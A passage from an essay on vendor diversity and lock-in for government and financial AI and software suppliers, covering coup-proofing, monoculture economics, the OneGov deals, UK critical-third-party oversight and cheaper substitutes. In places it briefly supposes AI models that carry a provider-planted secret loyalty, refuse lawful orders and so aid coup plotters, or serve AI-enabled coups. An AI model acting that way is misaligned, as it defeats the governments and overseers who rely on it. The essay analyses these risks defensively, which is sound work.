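Many people who distrust the government's motives in this dispute might still agree with the department that AI companies should not decide what an army may do. Voters can remove a government and courts can rule on its orders, but neither voters nor soldiers choose an AI company's chief executive. A provider's judgment may also be wrong. If its models refused a lawful order while the army was defending the government against a coup, they would help the plotters.

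Forethought's analysis gives some support to this view, because it lists the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Letting one of them decide which operations an army can carry out would concentrate power in the way coup-proofing is meant to prevent. A government with several providers is less vulnerable to any one of them, whether that provider plants a secret loyalty in its AI or openly withdraws its service.

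The same freedom to switch suppliers also helps a government that wants to do something unlawful. A country should therefore make switching easy if it fears its suppliers more than its leaders. If it fears its leaders more, it has a reason to make switching slow or to require approval from outside the executive, such as from a legislative committee.

Another possibility is to put the limits into law instead of contracts. Private companies would then not be setting military policy, and a government could not escape the limits by changing provider, because they would apply to every provider. This would answer the department's objection to restrictions imposed by vendors, but it would work only if somebody could enforce the law against the government.

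The law would also have to prohibit the dangerous uses. Davidson told AXRP that under current law it might be legal to program military robots to follow only the head of state's instructions. If he is right, a contract that allowed all lawful uses would allow that too.

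## What diversity costs and what can replace it

Vendor diversity is a daily burden, but it helps only when one of the vendors is attacked, has an outage or withdraws. Rulers who divide their armies make a similar trade, accepting weaker armies in return for protection from coups. For software, the burden depends heavily on whether each institution runs several products or each runs only one, with different institutions choosing different products.

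### How the costs arise

The most obvious cost is duplication. A ministry that runs two mail systems needs administrators who understand both, and it has to test its other programs with each. Cowan estimated in 2003 that running two different systems costs roughly twice as much as running one. That is a fair guess for a ministry that keeps a complete second system for everybody, but dividing the staff between two products costs less. A ministry that divides 1,000 officials this way still buys only 1,000 licences, though it may lose a bulk discount and still needs two kinds of expert.

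If five ministries use vendor A and five use vendor B, most of the duplication disappears, because each ministry maintains only one system. The remaining extra work falls on people who serve all ten ministries, such as a central security team, and on officials who move between ministries.

The same arrangement makes it harder for ministries to work together. Ten ministries form 45 pairs, and in 25 of those pairs the two ministries would use different products. Their staff may lose formatting or comments when they exchange documents. Garland, a government procurement lawyer, wrote in a 2026 Federal News Network article on AI contracts that office programs from different vendors took roughly two decades to become compatible and still work together unevenly.

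Using products from two vendors can slow patching, because someone has to test each patch before installing it widely. Suppose a team needs three days to test a patch. If both vendors release patches on the same day, the team finishes testing the second on the sixth day, so attackers have three more days to exploit the flaw it fixes. The delay arises only where one team looks after both products, and hiring a second team would remove it.

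A second product also gives attackers another way in. In the earlier example, when the four institutions moved from one platform to two independent ones, the chance of at least one being compromised rose from 5 to 9.8 per cent a year, although a compromise of all four became much less likely.

The drawbacks of diversity can be much greater when one vendor is clearly better than the rest. Suppose attackers defeat the best product in 2 per cent of years and its closest competitor in 8 per cent, independently, and that defeating a product compromises every ministry using it. If all ten ministries use the best product, an average of 0.2 ministries are compromised each year. If five of them move to the competitor, the average rises to 0.5, while the chance that all ten are compromised drops from 2 per cent to 0.16 per cent. A government that mainly feared losing everything at once might accept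 this. It should keep all ten on the best product if a spy could get what he wanted from any one ministry, because splitting them raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 2 to 9.8 per cent.

A weaker AI model makes more mistakes even when nobody attacks. If one model sorts 97 per cent of letters correctly and another sorts 94 per cent, a ministry that receives 1,000 letters a day will make 30 more mistakes a day with the second. However, the less popular vendor isn't always the weaker one. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some of Microsoft's competitors already had controls that could have stopped or detected the 2023 intrusion.

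Few of these costs have reliable measurements, and most of the available figures are estimates or calculations.

| Cost | Available figure | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate licences, staff and testing | About twice the cost for two systems (Cowan's estimate) | Applies to a full second system, not to staff divided between two products |
| Lost interoperability | No general figure | Depends on how much the institutions exchange |
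| Slower patching | No general figure | Depends on whether one team tests both products |
| More points of entry | From 5 to 9.8 per cent a year in the four-institution example | A calculation from an assumed risk |
| Use of a weaker product | No general figure | Depends on how far ahead the best vendor is |

### Connecting software as a shared weak point

Different products can work together if they follow a common standard or if another program translates between them. But the translating program can become a shared weak point. For example, an attacker who controls LiteLLM, which connects software to different model providers, can steal an agency's keys to every provider it uses.

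Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance each year of taking over an agency's account with each of two providers, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of losing both accounts in a year is then 0.25 per cent. If the agency reaches both through a connecting program that also has a 5 per cent risk, the chance of losing both rises to 5.2 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent risk of using one provider without the program.

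An agency can reduce this danger by keeping the second provider's key on another machine until it needs the key. It also helps a government if its agencies don't all use the same connecting program.

Open standards, such as those used for email, carry less of this risk because several companies can write their own software to follow them. Garland points out that email's main standard dates from 1982, before any commercial email vendor was large enough to block it, and that this is why Gmail users can still write to people on Outlook or AOL. A mistake in one company's code would not affect everyone, although a mistake in the standard still could.

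AI has no comparable standard for moving a customized system from one provider to another. Garland says that nobody has defined what such a move would involve, so a government can't yet write a precise requirement for it into a contract. An agency that customizes an openly available model can run the result on any suitable computer, so Garland goes too far in saying that this kind of transfer doesn't exist. But the agency still can't transfer the customization to a different model.

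### Why buyers choose the same product

A product can become more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call a network effect. If nine ministries use vendor A's product, the tenth can easily exchange documents with them only if it also chooses A. All ten might be safer if they were split evenly between vendors A and B, but the first ministry to switch would bear most of the inconvenience.

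Buyers can also end up with the same product without network effects. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms, each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

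An invented example with three candidates, two equally good and one poor, shows how this can go wrong. The table gives the chance that each source ranks the poor candidate first, second or last.

| Source | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own recruiter | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| The shared algorithm | 5% | 33% | 62% |

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first gets a good candidate 95 per cent of the time. The other firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is good only 67 per cent of the time. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each has an 81 per cent chance of a good hire.

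If both firms use their own recruiters, the firm that hires first gets a good candidate 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent of cases, it hires the poor candidate, so the second firm is certain to get a good one. When the first firm has hired a good candidate, the second firm's recruiter prefers the poor candidate to the remaining good one 30 per cent of the time. This happens if he ranked the poor candidate first (10 per cent), or second behind the good one just hired (half of 40 per cent). The second firm therefore makes a good hire 73 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7), and each firm's overall chance is 81.5 per cent.

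The same method gives a firm's chance of a good hire in every combination:

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 81.0% | 87.8% |
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 80.8% | 81.5% |

Each of the two firms does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both choose it. Each then has an 81 per cent chance of a good hire, compared with 81.5 per cent if both had used their own recruiters. The algorithm's first choice is better than a recruiter's, but its second choice is worse than an independent recruiter's choice.

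The firms would do best as a pair if one used the algorithm and the other used its recruiter, which would give them an average chance of 84.3 per cent. But the firm with the recruiter would have only an 80.8 per cent chance, so it would gain by switching to the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking.

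These conditions don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm doesn't affect the quality of decisions. Both firms can also be better off sharing the algorithm if it is much more accurate than their recruiters.

The loss may also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms' combined results were about 4 per cent worse with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell only from 0.552 to 0.551.

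In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms choosing selfishly always achieve at least half of the best possible total, however many firms and sources of advice there are. (Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the earlier paper, is a different person.) The proof assumes, roughly, that each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly, and that no hire has negative value.

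The limit follows from comparing the firms' selfish choices with the best arrangement. If the people hired under selfish choices account for at least half of the best total, the limit holds immediately. Otherwise, more than half of that total comes from people who are still available to the firms that would hire them in the best arrangement. Each of those firms could switch to the source it would use in that arrangement and expect to do at least as well as hiring the person it would get there. Since no firm wants to switch, each must already be getting at least that much.

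A guarantee of half still allows a large loss, though Kleinberg and colleagues found it reassuring. Kleinberg and Raghavan also showed that when a bad hire can cost a firm more than he produces, firms' selfish choices can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

Neither paper considers attackers, who would make the shared algorithm riskier by exploiting one flaw against every firm. But buyers of security software face a similar conflict. Each ministry in the earlier example would prefer the product that attackers compromise in 2 per cent of years to the one they compromise in 8 per cent. Only someone responsible for all ten ministries has a strong reason to worry about them all being compromised at once.

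### When diversity pays for a single firm

A single firm may also have a selfish reason to diversify. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan examined this in *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, using a model in which computers running the same software can fail together and then wait for repairs.

Suppose an attack disables ten identical servers and the firm's only technician needs one day to repair each. The first server is down for one day, the second for two, and so on up to ten days for the last, which makes 55 days of lost service. Now suppose that half of the servers run a different product, and that separate attacks disable each half, the second coming after the technician has repaired the damage from the first. Each attack causes 15 days of lost service, so the total is 30. Ten servers fail in both cases, but diversity cuts the lost service by almost half.

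In insurance and investment, diversification usually makes losses more predictable without changing their average size, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. But Chen and her colleagues found that uniform software raises a firm's average loss, so even a firm that cares only about the average can gain from diversity. They concluded that firms that consider the benefits of compatibility but ignore joint failures will buy too much of the same software.

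Hiring more technicians can also shorten the queue, as a second product does. With ten technicians, the firm in the example could repair all ten servers in a day and would lose ten days of service in total, whether the servers failed together or separately. The researchers' model therefore compares diversification with spending on prevention and on repair staff.

The firm also has to decide which computers should run each product. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* presents a way to find the best distribution when different products share some flaws.

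The argument about repairs applies to attacks that stop computers from working but not to theft, because repairing a server quickly won't recover the secrets that a spy has copied from it.

### AI for a dollar per agency

In August 2025, the US General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, made a series of agreements called OneGov. The agreements gave the executive branch access to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for $1 per agency, and to Google's Gemini for 47 cents. Garland reports that by May 2026, OneGov had given 3.4 million government users access to AI. That is somewhat more than the estimated size of the federal workforce, so the figure may include some people more than once. It also includes everyone with access, whether or not they used the products.

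Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force and Space Force, protested to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews complaints about federal contracts. He called the agreements "100% designed to get people locked in". The office dismissed his protests in December because it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not rule on their merits.

Chaillan's argument depends on a limit in the low-priced agreements, which generally cover the screens where officials type their questions but not the programming interfaces that let an agency connect its own software to a model. An agency needs those interfaces to build a system that can send the same work to any of several providers. Without them, its staff may get used to one product while the agency has no easy way to switch.

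However, the agreements also make it cheaper to try several providers, since an agency could buy all three products for $2.47. In February 2026, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. An agency whose staff already used ChatGPT or Gemini as well would have found the order much easier to follow.

Garland compares the agreements with a $4.65 billion contract, worth $930 million a year, that the Department of Veterans Affairs signed for Microsoft software in April 2025. He suggests a $1 agreement could grow into something similar after 30 years. He says Microsoft rarely faces real competition for government work because agencies almost always renew.

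The comparison is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't measure lock-in. The department would have to pay for office software even if switching were free, and the $4.65 billion figure doesn't separate that cost from the extra Microsoft can charge because leaving is difficult. AI customers may also have more choice than buyers of office software had, at least while several companies make models of similar quality.

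Garland also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the AI industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing power. Prices may well rise, but Bain's figure is not a forecast of what customers will agree to pay.

GSA has proposed a contract clause that covers data ownership, among other things. Garland thinks this is useful but not enough. An agency may own its documents and still be unable to move the search index, customized model or automated assistants it built from them on one provider's platform. The agency could make a later move easier by keeping its instructions, source documents and test cases in ordinary files. It would still have to rebuild the system, but would not have to work out again what the system was supposed to do.

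### Customers without a second supplier

Lock-in is most damaging when a supplier withdraws its product. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and any institution that relied on either had to move its work to another model or stop that work.

Anthropic's other models kept running, so many customers could have switched to one of them without changing provider. This would have been the easiest move, because they already had accounts and their programs worked with Anthropic's service. But it would not have helped if the order had covered all of the company's models.

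A second American provider would have covered that case, but not a future order that applied to the whole American industry. A foreign customer that feared such an order could buy from a provider in another country, or download an open model and run it on its own computers. Nobody can remotely withdraw a downloaded copy, but the customer would need suitable machines and staff to run it, and the model might be less capable.

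A substitute for a withdrawn model can have the same flaws as the first, because a withdrawal, unlike an attack, doesn't exploit them. But the substitute has to work, and an untested model may not. Instructions written for one model can produce poor results from another, and staff may not discover this until the first model is gone.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that rules on trustworthy AI overlook dependence on a single outside provider. A bank's AI system can be accurate, fair and well documented, yet the bank may have no rehearsed way to continue without that provider. Shelby proposes that firms list their AI dependencies, classify them by how important and how replaceable they are, and decide in advance what to do if each one fails.

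### Oversight of shared suppliers in British finance

The United Kingdom has taken another approach, which is to supervise the suppliers that many firms share. A law passed in 2023 allows the Treasury to designate a company as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then jointly oversee the company's services to financial firms. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the regulators can demand information, assess how well a supplier would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules.

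The Treasury's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five companies on 17 November. Besides BlackRock and Bloomberg, these were Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide payments and other financial technology.

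None of the nine is mainly an AI model developer, like OpenAI or Anthropic. Some AI services may still come under the regime, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer models through their clouds. But the regulators oversee only services that are important to the whole financial system, so designating Google's cloud business doesn't automatically bring every use of Gemini under supervision.

This could change, since a parliamentary committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might also need to consider specific AI firms.

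In 2026, third parties supplied 53 per cent of the AI systems that British financial firms considered most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). These percentages don't show whether the firms all buy from the same company.

The survey also found that only 24 per cent of respondents had deep knowledge of the third-party systems they used, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves. Most relied on contracts and vendor assurances. A bank in that position would find it hard to tell whether two vendors had built their products on the same model.

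Supervision can make a shared supplier more reliable, but the firms that use it remain a monoculture. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* describes oversight as limited to the resilience of the services supplied to UK financial firms. Those firms are still responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, including deciding whether to have a second supplier.

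Regulators may also find AI failures harder to recognise than ordinary outages. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model whose decisions become less accurate as a bank takes on new kinds of customers. The model still answers every request on time, so a system that checks only for interruptions would miss the problem. A model with a secret loyalty could pass the same check, because it would also keep working.

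### Cheaper substitutes

Institutions can get some of the protection that a second vendor would provide without buying from one. Four common measures each work against different kinds of attack and failure.

One substitute for vendor diversity is the automated diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended, which makes each copy of a program slightly different. Many exploits depend on knowing where a particular piece of a program's code is in memory. Address randomisation moves the code around, so an exploit that works on one machine will usually crash the program on another. Computer scientists were proposing randomised programs by 1997, reasoning that attackers who had to tailor every intrusion would attack only valuable targets. Microsoft later included address randomisation in Windows Vista.

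Suppose randomisation puts a program's code in any one of 256 places, and an attacker makes one guess at each of 400 institutions. Without randomisation, the exploit would work at all 400. With it, the attacker can expect to get into one or two, and the crashes at the others may alert the defenders. The chance that at least one attack will succeed is still 79 per cent. An attacker who can keep guessing, or who finds another flaw that reveals where the code is, will do much better.

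A stronger version runs two differently randomised copies side by side and stops if they behave differently. An attack that works on one copy should fail on the other, but running both takes about twice as much computing as running one.

Randomisation costs buyers very little because the vendor handles most of it, but it doesn't protect them against stolen keys or malicious code in the vendor's own updates. There is also no proven equivalent for AI models. An institution can give its copy of a model different instructions, but Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the style of instruction did almost nothing to stop programs written by the same model from failing together.

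Vendors can also stage their updates, sending each one to a few customers before everyone else. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of its customers' computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging works well when the damage is immediate and obvious, but it would probably not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, which nobody noticed for months.

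Staged updates also delay security patches for some customers. Attackers can study a patch that the first group has received, find the flaw it fixes, and attack customers who are still waiting. A vendor may therefore need to release urgent patches faster, which leaves less time to notice a faulty one.

Separating networks limits how far an attacker can go after breaking in, and it might have limited NotPetya's spread through Maersk. But separation doesn't help if every network receives the same corrupted update directly from the vendor, or if they all use a hosted service that an attacker has taken over. It also makes it harder for people to share information, as using incompatible products does.

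A standby system lets an institution keep working after its main system stops. It can be cheaper than running two complete systems every day because it only needs to handle essential work. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes how the payments company Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once, so that payments can continue if one provider has a disruption. However, a flaw in Form3's own software could still affect the service on all of them.

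A standby also has to be ready when the institution needs it. Staff who have never used it may not know how, and it may lack recent documents or security patches. A ministry could find such problems by doing its essential work on the standby for one day each month. If the standby is an AI model, the ministry could also test it on past cases and compare its answers with decisions officials have already checked.

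The table compares the four measures.

| Event | Randomised programs | Staged updates | Separated networks | Tested standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a shared flaw | Stop many attacks that depend on memory locations | No protection | Limit how far the attacker can go | Can restore service if it lacks the flaw |
| Corrupted update | No protection | Help if someone notices the damage early | Limit how far the attacker can go | Can restore service if it hasn't installed the update |
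| Theft of a hosted vendor's key | No protection | No protection | Little protection | Doesn't prevent theft of data |
| Worm | Slow its spread | No protection | Can stop it at the barrier | Can restore service if the worm hasn't reached it |
| Secret loyalty in an AI model | No protection | Little protection if the loyalty stays hidden | Can limit which systems the model controls | Helps only after discovery, if it uses a model without the loyalty |
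| Outage or withdrawal | No protection | Prevent some outages caused by faulty updates | Little protection | Keeps essential work going if it doesn't depend on the same supplier |

None of these measures would have stopped attackers from using Microsoft's stolen key to get into customers' mailboxes in 2023. A vendor could reduce that danger by giving each ministry its own signing key, so that a stolen key would open only one ministry's mail. The vendor would also have to store the keys separately, because a thief who broke into a common store could take them all.
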